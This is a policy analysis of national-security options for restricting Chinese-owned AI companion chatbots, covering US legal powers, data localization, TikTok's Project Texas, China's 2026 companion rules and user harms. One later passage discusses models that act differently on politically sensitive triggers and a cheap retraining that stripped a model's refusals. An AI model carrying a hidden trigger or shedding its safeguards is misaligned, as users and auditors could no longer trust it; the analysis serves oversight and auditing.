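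FDD proposes modeling a security review of companion chatbots on Team Telecom, a group of federal departments that examines foreign ownership in telecommunications. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would share findings from its inquiry into companion chatbots with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Those agencies would then assess whether foreign powers could exploit the apps.

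Team Telecom has influence because it advises the Federal Communications Commission, which can refuse or revoke the licenses that phone and cable companies need. Courts have upheld the commission's decisions to revoke the authorizations of Chinese-controlled carriers. Companion chatbots need no federal license, so the proposed review could produce an assessment but couldn't block anything. FDD does not ask for the power to block them.

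The inquiry is also a poor source on foreign control. The FTC opened it in September 2025 by sending orders to seven American companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI. Their answers could explain how companions store conversations and encourage attachment, but not who in Shanghai can read conversations on Talkie. The proposal would be more useful if the FTC also questioned the companies behind the largest foreign-owned apps. Its findings could then support a designation under PAFACA or a case at the Commerce Department.

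Recent bills in Congress on AI companions have mostly dealt with children. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires safeguards. Neither measure depends on who owns the app, and neither creates a security review or a forced sale. Lawmakers are still active on the subject, so an official should search for newer bills and executive orders before choosing which legal power to use.

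### How Britain, the EU and India differ

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also applies only to acquisitions, but it defines the target more broadly than the American rules. The government can review the purchase of a foreign company that supplies services to people in Britain, even if the company has no British office. If one Chinese company bought another's companion app, Britain might be able to intervene where CFIUS could not. Neither country could use investment screening against a company that built its app and still owns it.

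In the European Union, national governments decide under a common framework whether to block foreign investments. Data protection law has had more effect on chatbots. Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, and blocked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek in January 2025. It did not need to show that either company was a security threat. Data protection law can therefore apply to an app that has only private chats, but it can't make the owner sell.

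India has the broadest power of the three. Section 69A of its Information Technology Act lets the government block an online service to protect national security, without requiring an acquisition, a minimum number of users or an offer of a sale. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, India used this power to block 59 apps with Chinese links, including TikTok. It could block any companion chatbot quickly in the same way. But blocking orders are generally confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the evidence justified them.

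### Comparing the American powers

For a Chinese purchase of an American companion chatbot, an official should start with CFIUS. For an app like Talkie, PAFACA is the stronger choice if there is enough public evidence about the app's data, because Congress wrote the law for foreign-owned apps and the Supreme Court has upheld its use against TikTok. For a Chinese companion chatbot that offers only private chats, the Commerce Department is probably the only federal body that could impose a ban under current law.

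| Power | Trigger | Reach over companions | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, purchase of control | A foreigner could gain control of an American business | American companions that a foreigner buys | Doesn't cover apps built abroad |
| CFIUS, minority stake | Special rights in a business with sensitive personal data | American companions with enough health, location or financial data | The private-message category leaves out chats with a bot |
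| PAFACA | Foreign-adversary control, one million monthly users, shared user content and a presidential finding | Apps with user-made characters, and perhaps the same owner's other apps | The TikTok ruling was narrow, and the exemption for review apps is untested |
| Commerce Department | Undue or unacceptable risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Foreign-owned companions of any design, and probably Chinese model suppliers | IEEPA's exceptions for communications and informational materials |
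| Review modeled on Team Telecom | None yet, because it is only a proposal | Any companion the agencies choose to study | No license to refuse and no power to block |

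## Deciding whether data localization would work

A rule that kept Americans' conversations on American servers would make the conversations harder for a foreign state to get, but only if the rule also controlled who can log in, which company's model reads the messages and who holds the encryption keys. It would do little to stop a chatbot's owner from changing what the characters tell users. The best evidence comes from TikTok, which has tried localization twice in the United States and once in Europe.

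### Following one message

A woman in Ohio types to a Chinese-owned companion chatbot, "Mike ships out on the 9th and I can't sleep." Her phone encrypts the message and sends it to the app's server. The encryption protects the message from eavesdroppers in transit, but the server has to decrypt it to use it. The server adds the persona file and the saved facts about her, then sends everything to a model. After the model replies, the app saves a note for later conversations that her husband Mike deploys on the 9th and that she has insomnia.

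Copies of the message can then spread. A safety filter may flag it, and a human reviewer may read it. An engineer may add it to the next model's training data. Overnight, a backup program copies the whole database to a second site.

| Point | What a localization rule would have to require | What stays open if only storage moves |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | No tracking code that sends data abroad, and an outside check of each app update | Trackers report her location and device, and an update can collect more |
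| App server | Processing in the United States, by staff beyond the reach of the owner's government | Engineers abroad log in and read messages as they arrive |
| Model | A supplier outside the adversary's control that runs the model in the United States and forwards nothing | Every message goes abroad to get its reply |
| Memory store | American storage, keys in the hands of an American custodian, and a log of every lookup | Anyone abroad with a login or a key can read the saved facts |
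| Safety review | Reviewers in the United States, or removal of identifying details first | Reviewers abroad read some of the most distressed conversations |
| Training set | No export of conversations, or of models that can repeat them | Engineers abroad keep copies outside the main database |
| Backup | American backups, and proof that old foreign copies are gone | Old copies remain abroad |

Which staff can access the data matters more than where it is stored. An engineer in Shanghai who can open a user's record can also copy it, so a useful localization rule has to treat viewing data from abroad as exporting it.

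Control of encryption keys and control of software updates should be assessed together. An American custodian can refuse to unlock stored files, but the server has to process readable text whenever a user is chatting. An owner who can install new code on that server could make it send copies of the text elsewhere.

Storage is the easiest part for a company to move and for an inspector to confirm, so a weak rule will probably cover only storage. An American companion chatbot that kept its files in Oregon but used MiniMax to generate replies would comply with such a rule while sending every conversation to a Chinese company.

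### Project Texas

TikTok's first American plan covered most of these points. Perault and Sacks (2023) describe it in *Project Texas* from notes they took at a private briefing by TikTok executives, so their account covers what the company promised, not what outsiders had verified. Perault's research center had also received funding from TikTok.

TikTok created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), for employees who handled American users' data, software code or content moderation. These employees had to be US citizens or green card holders, and the government could veto hires. TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's board, but CFIUS would review the nominees, and the board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance.

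Oracle, the American cloud company, would host the platform and monitor data entering and leaving the subsidiary. Oracle and a second inspector would both examine the source code. No software could run until Oracle had digitally signed it, and Oracle would deliver the updates to the app stores. Other outside parties would audit the arrangement, and one would confirm that TikTok had deleted old American data from its servers in Singapore and Virginia.

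Some data would still leave the country under localization. A TikTok user in France can't like an American's video or get a message from an American unless data crosses the border. A companion app needs fewer such transfers, because a private chat with a character involves no second user. Its data should therefore be easier to keep in the country than TikTok's, except where users publish characters for a worldwide audience.

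TikTok estimated that the subsidiary would cost $1.5 billion to set up and $700 million to $1 billion a year to run. Critics objected to the plan for opposite reasons. The Internet Governance Project's *TikTok's Project Texas* (2023) called it "security theater" against a threat that did not exist. Pirate Wires' *Limited Exceptions Clause Casts Doubt* argued that vague exceptions might let staff share data with ByteDance's internal audit team, the department that had tracked journalists.

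According to TikTok's timeline, the company cut off staff outside the program from its Oracle systems in October 2022. But in January 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers had sometimes told workers in the program to share data with colleagues elsewhere in TikTok and at ByteDance without using official channels. The data sometimes included email addresses, birth dates and IP addresses. People with legitimate access had apparently bypassed the technical barrier by sharing the data themselves. That would be even easier at a companion app, because the most damaging thing a user has written can fit in one pasted paragraph.

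The government never accepted the plan. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling, officials objected that some American data could still reach China, that they lacked the means to monitor compliance, and that they did not trust ByteDance to comply. The government also argued that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines, which Oracle had estimated would take three years to review. TikTok complained that officials had stopped engaging with its proposal.

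A companion app probably has far less code, but much of its behavior comes from a model made up of billions of numbers that no inspector can read line by line.

### The January 2026 joint venture

The sale that followed kept much of Project Texas but changed the ownership. The three lead investors in the TikTok USDS Joint Venture are Oracle, Silver Lake (an American private equity firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment firm), with 15 percent each. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, and smaller investors hold the remaining 35.1 percent. They include an affiliate of Susquehanna, an American trading firm that was already a large ByteDance shareholder. Most of the seven directors are American, but TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, also has a seat.

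The venture controls American users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance. It plans to retrain the algorithm on American data in Oracle's cloud, and Oracle helps it review the source code. TikTok's global business still manages advertising, marketing, e-commerce and the links between the American app and the rest of the world. Shepardson recalls that Reuters reported before the deal closed that ByteDance would keep ownership of these US business operations. Advertising relies on information about users, so an inspector would need to check what data passes from the venture to those operations.

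In May 2026, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the forced-sale law, wrote to Oracle that the license preserved the relationship with ByteDance that Congress had tried to end. He doubted that reviewers would catch malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch. He also complained that the venture had not explained how retraining would prevent manipulation, and that Oracle had repeatedly refused to brief his staff. He presented no evidence of manipulation, but four months after the deal closed, he was still asking whether anyone had finished reviewing the original code.

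Retraining would probably do less to remove a slant from a companion chatbot than from a video feed. A recommendation algorithm learns mainly from what its users watch, so new data can change it a great deal. A language model gets most of its facts and views from a large body of text before release, and further training on American chats might leave a slant in place.

### Europe's version

TikTok has a similar program in Europe called Project Clover, with a budget of €12 billion over ten years. It stores European users' data in dedicated data centers, and NCC Group, a British security firm, monitors access to the data.

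In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the European Union, fined the company €530 million. Of this, €485 million was for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million was for failing to tell users about it properly. The transfers consisted of staff in China remotely accessing data stored on servers elsewhere. EU law allows such transfers only if the data gets essentially the same protection as it would in Europe, and the commission found that TikTok had not shown this.

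During the inquiry, TikTok told the commission that it stored no European data on Chinese servers. In April 2025, it admitted it had discovered some there two months earlier. The commission opened a second inquiry that July. TikTok appealed the fine, arguing that the decision covered a period before Project Clover's safeguards were in place. It also maintained that it had never given European data to the Chinese authorities. An assessor should check the current status of the appeal and the second inquiry.

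The commission did not have to prove that a Chinese agency had read anything. Its approach suits companion apps because it puts the burden on the company to show who can open the conversations. TikTok's late discovery is also a warning to assessors that a company can be wrong about where its own data is.

### What the bulk-data rule covers

The nearest American equivalent is a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, in force since April 8, 2025. The department's *Data Security* overview calls the rule's measures "effectively export controls". The rule limits how American people and companies may give "covered persons" access to large amounts of sensitive data. A foreign company is a covered person if its main place of business is in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or if owners from those countries hold at least half of it. Its employees abroad are covered too.

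The rule applies once the data passes a threshold within 12 months.

| Type of data | Threshold | What a companion app might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | Almost certainly none |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people | Almost certainly none |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people | Voiceprints, if the app enrolls users' voices |
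| Location to within 1,000 meters | More than 1,000 devices | The phone's location |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people | Remarks about depression, medication or sexual health |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people | Card and purchase records, but perhaps not a casual remark about debt |
| Linked personal identifiers | More than 100,000 people | An email address together with an advertising ID |

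When a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it from the rule. The rule covers two kinds of data in any amount: precise locations at listed government sites, and sensitive data that a seller markets as belonging to government employees or soldiers.

Chat text can qualify, mainly as health data, as it can under the CFIUS rules. If one user in five mentions a health problem, an app would pass the 10,000-person threshold at about 50,000 American users. CFIUS's usual threshold for sensitive data is one million people. Affairs and workplace grudges again fall outside every category, though the same transcript will often contain something that is covered.

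The rule excludes personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and a company might claim that this exclusion covers chats with a companion. That argument looks weak if the company sends thousands of users' transcripts to a paid supplier. But there appears to be no ruling on whether a conversation with a machine is a personal communication.

### Whether the rule reaches a companion app

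The rule mostly does not cover apps like Talkie, which collect conversations directly from their users. It bans "data brokerage" only where the recipient "did not collect or process the data directly from the individuals".

The Justice Department's rule also restricts agreements with foreign vendors, and a Talkie subscriber buys a service from one. But the rule's thresholds apply only to data that passes between one American party and one foreign party, and a single user can't supply health data on 10,000 people. Talkie's Singapore company could apparently collect millions of Americans' conversations without anyone breaking the rule.

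The result changes when an American company runs the app and a Chinese company supplies the model. A California company whose companion app gets its replies from MiniMax has a vendor agreement with a covered person. Above the thresholds, that agreement is legal only if the company meets federal security requirements and has an independent audit every year. The requirements are meant to keep covered persons from seeing identifiable data, but MiniMax's model needs the text of a message to generate a reply. The company would probably have to remove names, places and other identifying clues before sending each message, which is difficult to do well with intimate text.

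An American app can also break the rule through advertising. Passing the IP addresses and advertising IDs of more than 100,000 American devices to an advertising exchange in China counts as prohibited brokerage.

The rule could also apply if a Chinese owner set up an American subsidiary to hold the conversations. The subsidiary would count as American, so sending the data to its parent could be illegal. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, a US company breaks the rule by selling or licensing its cars' location data to a Chinese parent that wants to develop AI. In another, an American subsidiary breaks the rule by licensing its parent a chatbot that can reproduce the health data in its training set.

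This is a good argument for requiring an American subsidiary as part of any localization order. The requirement would bring the app under a rule that doesn't currently cover it and give prosecutors a company within U.S. jurisdiction. The maximum civil penalty is about $368,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

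The exemptions would still leave gaps. A company may share data with a Chinese affiliate for routine business such as payroll and customer support. If the woman in Ohio complained about a reply, support staff in China might legally be able to open her conversation. The exemption does not cover product development, or giving an affiliate access so that it can obey an order under China's national security laws. Other exemptions cover financial services, and also investments where CFIUS has already imposed data safeguards.

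The Justice Department refused to add an exemption for people who consent to share their data. It reasoned that the public lacks the information to judge the security risk, and that many individual choices together endanger everyone. This reasoning fits companion apps well. The woman in Ohio can consent to share information about her own insomnia, but her chats also reveal her husband's deployment date.

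### Why localization does less about influence

Localization rules mainly control data leaving the country, but the instructions that steer a character come in from abroad. To control those instructions, a rule would have to give an independent American team sole authority to approve persona files, scheduled messages, filters and new versions of the model. The owner would then lose most of its control over the product, which would be closer to a forced sale than to data localization.

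An independent American operator might still use a Chinese model. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that run Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes the report's case studies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and this arrangement removes the developer's ordinary route to the conversations.

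The committees' remaining concern is the model's behavior. They warn that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products, and that those products keep the original's training. For example, the coding company Anysphere based its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. The committees add that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. They cite research in which some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

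A companion could in principle behave normally until a user mentioned Taiwan or a military job. The coding research doesn't show that any companion does this, and writing insecure code is a different fault from steering a conversation. The report, by the two committees' Republican chairmen, also argues for American models. Still, the report gives auditors a reason to test companions on sensitive subjects as well as ordinary ones.

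An American operator can retrain a downloaded model. Bot Mutiny estimates that cutting the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent took only $4,400. The report presents this as a danger because it removes safeguards against misuse. But the low cost also suggests that a companion company could train out a known political slant. A hidden trigger would be harder to remove, since someone would first have to find it.

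Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, assessors would not have to obtain a companion app's contracts.

### What localization costs and how it can weaken security

Project Texas cost roughly $4 to $6 a year to run for each of TikTok's 170 million American users. At the same rate, an app with 2 million American users would pay $8 million to $12 million a year, and probably more, because some expenses, such as a security team and annual audits, don't shrink with the number of users. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart together bring in about $26 million a year worldwide, if they still earn at their 2025 rate. Full localization could therefore drive a company like MiniMax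 out of the American companion market without a formal ban.

In 2014, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a research group that favors free trade, estimated that the localization rules governments had recently proposed or enacted would reduce national output by amounts ranging from 0.1 percent in India to 1.7 percent in Vietnam. These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of a rule covering only a handful of apps, which would be far smaller.

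Localization can also make data less secure. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo of the Georgia Institute of Technology compared strict localization with an international list of 14 types of security control and found that it would interfere with 13 of them. For example, a security team that can't combine logs from different countries may miss an attacker who moves between them. Keeping all data in one country can also expose it to physical attack. Ukraine required its government data to be stored in the country until shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when it changed the law to let agencies move the data to foreign clouds. A Russian missile hit a government data center early in the war.

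The United States is large enough to keep backups far apart, so the more realistic danger for a companion app is that an American copy is set up hastily and run by an inexperienced team. Together AI is based in the United States, and prompts still leaked from it.

Other governments could also copy the rule. If China or Russia required American companions to store local users' chats within its borders, its police could seize them more easily. The Internet Governance Project argues that national control over data encourages digital authoritarianism around the world. A rule limited to foreign adversaries' apps would set a narrower precedent, but other governments could adopt their own lists of adversaries.

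### Comparing the alternatives

Several other measures can protect conversations without recreating Project Texas. The ratings below are judgments, because nobody appears to have tested these measures against one another on companion apps.

| Measure | Effect on intelligence risk | Effect on influence risk | Cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American storage only | Small | None | Low to moderate | Fairly easy |
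| Full localization, including staff, keys and updates | Large | Moderate, if Americans also approve personas and models | Very high | Hard |
| Model and memory on the phone | Large | Small | Moderate, with weaker replies | Easy |
| Encrypted history with the key on the phone | Moderate | None | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Short retention | Moderate | None | Low, with poorer memory | Hard |
| Outside audits with canaries | Small, mainly by deterrence | Moderate, if auditors also test replies | Low | Easy to repeat, but a clean result proves little |
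| Privacy law for all owners | Moderate, across every app | Small | Spread across the industry | Hard when the company is abroad |

For a small foreign-owned app, the best trade-off is probably an encrypted history on the user's phone, an American-run model and regular outside tests. Running the model on the phone would be safer still, because the operator would never need to receive the conversation. A researcher could put the phone in airplane mode to see whether the companion still replied, then log what the app sent after reconnecting. But a phone can run only a fairly small model, and the owner could still change the companion's character through an update.

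End-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it, can't work in the usual way. A messaging company only carries scrambled text between two phones, but a companion app's model is the other party to the conversation and has to read the messages. The app can instead encrypt the saved history with a key that stays on the phone, and the phone would send only the relevant facts with each new message. A thief who copied the database couldn't read it, but a dishonest operator could still record messages as they arrived. Some cloud hosts use special hardware to hide messages even from their own staff, though the intruder at NEAR AI could have watched requests sent in the company's confidential mode.

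Short retention limits how far back someone with access can read. An app that deleted conversations after 30 days instead of two years would hold about 4 percent as much text at any moment. A state with continuing access could still save each day's messages before the app deleted them. A promise to delete is also hard to verify. In the Dragos test, MiniMax stored links from requests marked for zero retention. Canaries exposed that failure with little effort, so regular canary tests would be a sensible condition of any such promise.

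A privacy law covering all companies that own companion chatbots would do the most to curb the theft and sale of user data. The Justice Department regards privacy and security rules as complementary because privacy law protects individuals by limiting what companies collect and how they use it, while security rules address the collective danger that remains even when everyone shares data lawfully. An owner under secret orders could break an American privacy law with little fear of punishment unless the company had staff or assets in the United States.

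## Counting the costs of restricting companion apps

Users would open the app one day and find their character gone, whether the cause was a ban, a failed forced sale or a localization order the company couldn't afford to follow. Other people would be harmed too, but the evidence on most of these harms is limited.

| Who bears the cost | What they lose | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users | The character, and often the saved history | Studies of Replika and Soulmate, and reports from China in July 2026 |
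| Users in general | Any lasting benefit, minus any lasting harm | Trials on loneliness and dependence, mostly with general assistants |
| People who publish or talk to characters | Speech | One early ruling on chatbots, and older cases about foreign publications |
| The developer | Revenue, about $26 million a year for Talkie and its Chinese counterpart | Company accounts |
| The restricting country | Enforcement effort, possible retaliation, weaker pressure on domestic apps | TikTok, India's app bans and the sale of Character.AI |

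### What users lose when a companion disappears

Replika removed erotic role-play in early February 2023, around the time Italy ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data. Characters that had flirted with their users for months began to change the subject. Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared posts on Replika's Reddit forum from before and after the change, then ran surveys and experiments. Many users felt the company had replaced their companion with somebody else, and those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and value the new version less. Users of companion apps also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

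Replika restored the feature for existing users in late March, so the study covers a partial loss that the company soon reversed. A ban would take away the whole character. But people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user, and upset people have more reason to post.

The shutdown of Soulmate in September 2023 is closer to a ban. Its developer gave users about a week's notice. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed 58 of them around the closing date, and their reactions ran from indifference to grief like that after a death. Some rebuilt their companion in another app from saved descriptions and chats. Because the sample was small and made up of volunteers, the study shows the range of reactions but not how common each one is. An official would most want to know how many people were still grieving six months later, but neither study established this.

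If Talkie has 2 million adult users in the United States and one in ten would grieve the loss of their companion (an assumption, since nobody has measured it), a ban would hurt 200,000 people. The earlier central estimate was that 3,000 clearance holders had told the app something usable. Users' grief therefore belongs in the assessment, though comparing the two numbers doesn't settle whether a ban is justified, because exposing one officer could do more damage than ending many attachments.

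Companies also cause such losses without government action. In April 2026, the companion app CHAI hid all messages more than 14 days old as an experiment, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and some users could no longer see stories they had built over years. A fair estimate of a restriction's costs would account for the chance that the app would have changed or closed anyway.

### China's companion rules

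The largest recent withdrawal of companions happened in China, around new national rules that took effect on July 15, 2026. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, tutors and work assistants are outside them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main duties:

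- Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and need a guardian's consent to offer any other companion to a child under 14.
- They may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, the companion must stop, and may not prolong the conversation.
- Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history. Providers may not pass it to third parties without explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise.
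- Providers must file a safety assessment before launch, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.
- App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment before listing it.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a service to close.

Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the rules aim, among other things, to safeguard national security. Two of the prohibitions fit that aim. Companions may not generate content that endangers national security or incites subversion, and they may not coax state secrets or personal information out of users. The second prohibition directly addresses the intelligence risk, at least on paper.

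But the general rules on generative AI that China issued in 2023 open with almost the same words about national security. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Beijing sees companions as a special threat, and FDD's brief gives it too much weight. Most of the articles in the companion rules deal with dependency, children and data handling. *What to Know About China's First AI Companion Rules* (Feng, 2026) also describes dependency itself as the target.

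The rules also don't ban foreign ownership, and no article in the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) depends on who owns the provider. The companies most affected so far are Chinese. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules don't address foreign providers and probably don't apply to those offshore. PAFACA, by contrast, depends on ownership and doesn't limit how an American companion app treats its users.

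ByteDance told users of its assistant Doubao on July 3 that the characters they had built would stop working on July 15. Alibaba's Qwen made a similar announcement a day later and disabled humanlike characters on July 10, giving its users six days' notice. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

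ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Some users deleted the apps in protest. Others uploaded their chat histories to rival apps to try to revive their partners, or urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*, by Siu, Osawa and Yang, describes a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai who had relied on a Doubao companion for emotional support. These are individual stories, and nobody appears to have published figures on how many users were distressed or for how long.

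The rules did not require most of this. Adults in China may still have virtual partners, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters. According to Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. Two Chinese scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, agree that the rules do not clearly define key concepts or whom they regulate.

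The companies also had commercial reasons to leave. Wallstreetcn's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) points out that casual chat with characters uses a lot of computing power and earns little. It adds that on June 26, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 AI characters and tools, some of them MiniMax's, for violations. A large company may well prefer to close a marginal product if its legal duty is unclear. American officials should expect the same response to a vague restriction, and should count those voluntary closures along with the ones the restriction requires.

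### Whether companions do their users good

Losing a companion app harms users beyond the first weeks of grief if the app was improving their lives, but a restriction may leave them better off if the app was making their lives worse. Trials support some short-term benefit from using companions but give little reason to expect a large, lasting one.

The most favorable evidence for companion apps comes from another set of studies by De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. A week is too short to show whether people come to rely on the companion or see less of their friends.

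Companion apps may occasionally save lives. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford found that 30 said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom the app had failed or harmed were less likely to be using it. Still, a sudden shutdown could be dangerous for users like those 30.

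The longest well-known trial is less encouraging. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

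That last finding is quoted most often and is the easiest to misread. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off with none. The trial also used ChatGPT, which has no companion persona or romance plot, so its results may not apply to companion apps.

The four-week British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly varied the model's warmth, avoids the first of these problems. People became more attached to the warmer versions but got no clear mental health benefit. In a more recent two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, new university students texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short daily diary entry. Only texting with a fellow student clearly reduced loneliness.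 But few lonely people can find someone who will agree to text them every day.

Evidence from actual companion apps is mostly correlational. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that people who used the service for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. But unhappy people may be more likely to want a companion.

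The Express Tribune carried a Reuters report that Talkie's characters had sent sexual messages to minors, and that users could get past the app's age limit by stating a false age. One organization told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had heard from hundreds of people and families about chatbot harms, including self-harm, lost sleep and withdrawal from real relationships. Nobody knows what share of young users those families represent. Losing a companion can also distress children. The Herald Sun's *Inside the 'AI playground'* reports a teacher's account of a fifth-grade boy who arrived at school distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie, and with it "his girlfriend".

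A companion app probably has only a small lasting effect on a typical adult's well-being, whether good or bad, and a larger one on a minority of users. Restricting foreign-owned apps might not change these effects. If a Talkie user moves to an American app with the same design, the new app will provide much the same comfort and encourage much the same dependence, and the user will mainly lose the old character. Well-being is therefore a better reason to support or oppose rules for all companion apps than a restriction on foreign-owned ones.

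### Where users go after a removal

Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide in November 2026, citing sexual content. The removal came after reporters from the joint investigation of Talkie asked for comment on their findings about children. Apple did not specify whether minors had seen the content it reviewed (Fernandez, 2026, *Chatbot IA sur l'App Store*). It did not cite Chinese ownership or data security as a reason.

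Accounts of the removal date differ. Faisal cites a tracking site that found the app had disappeared between November 17 and 18 from all 51 national storefronts that had offered it. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) puts the removal on Wednesday, November 25, when the investigation appeared. The earlier date fits better with a company responding to reporters' questions before publication.

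Talkie stayed on Google Play and the web, and copies already on iPhones kept working. A soldier who had confided in the app for a year could continue, and MiniMax kept whatever data it had stored. The removal therefore did almost nothing to lower the intelligence risk from existing users, though it should reduce the number of new ones.

Talkie's earlier absence from Apple's American store gives some idea of the effect of a restriction. The app disappeared in December 2024 for what Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, describes as unspecified "technical reasons". According to the MiniMax filing that Fernandez cites, it was missing in some territories until February 2025, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. Over two to three months, that would be 1 million to 1.5 million fewer downloads. Even so, the combined monthly audience of Talkie and Xingye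 was more than a third larger in the first nine months of 2025 than in 2024. Talkie's own audience may have grown more slowly, but a temporary removal from one store clearly did not cripple the business. PAFACA would have a larger effect because it also binds Google and hosting companies.

A complete ban can still send users to another Chinese app. In January 2025, as the deadline for TikTok's sale approached, "TikTok refugees" joined Xiaohongshu, a Shanghai social media app known in English as RedNote. It topped Apple's US download chart, and a person close to the company told Reuters that more than 700,000 new users had joined in two days. RedNote had no equivalent of TikTok's Project Texas, so these users moved to an app with fewer safeguards than TikTok.

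The episode is easy to exaggerate. Even if all 700,000 were American TikTok users, they were only 0.4 percent of TikTok's American audience. Many joined as a protest or a joke, and interest faded once TikTok was back. In India, by contrast, Instagram introduced its short-video feature Reels within days of the 2020 ban on TikTok and other Chinese apps, and Indian start-ups competed for the same audience. India had blocked many Chinese apps at once, so its users had fewer Chinese alternatives.

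Companion users have more Chinese alternatives than TikTok users did. If the US government banned only Talkie, people looking for a similar app would soon find Linky, and probably PolyBuzz. Before acting against one app, officials should therefore trace the owners of its closest competitors. Users might also take their chat histories to the new app, as some did in China, so its owner would immediately receive years of conversation.

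### Whether a restriction limits speech

Three parties may be speakers or listeners on a companion app, and their legal positions differ: the company that runs the characters, the users who write and publish them, and the users who talk to them.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's replies as speech at that early stage because she found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She accepted, however, that the company could assert its users' right to receive information.

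The company settled that case and several others in 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, so no appeals court will review Conway's ruling. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a companion's replies are protected. A trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts, so an official should not plan on replies being unprotected.

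A Chinese owner would have a weak First Amendment claim of its own. In 2020, the US Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. MiniMax's Shanghai staff write personas and train models abroad, but an American subsidiary could claim rights for its own work.

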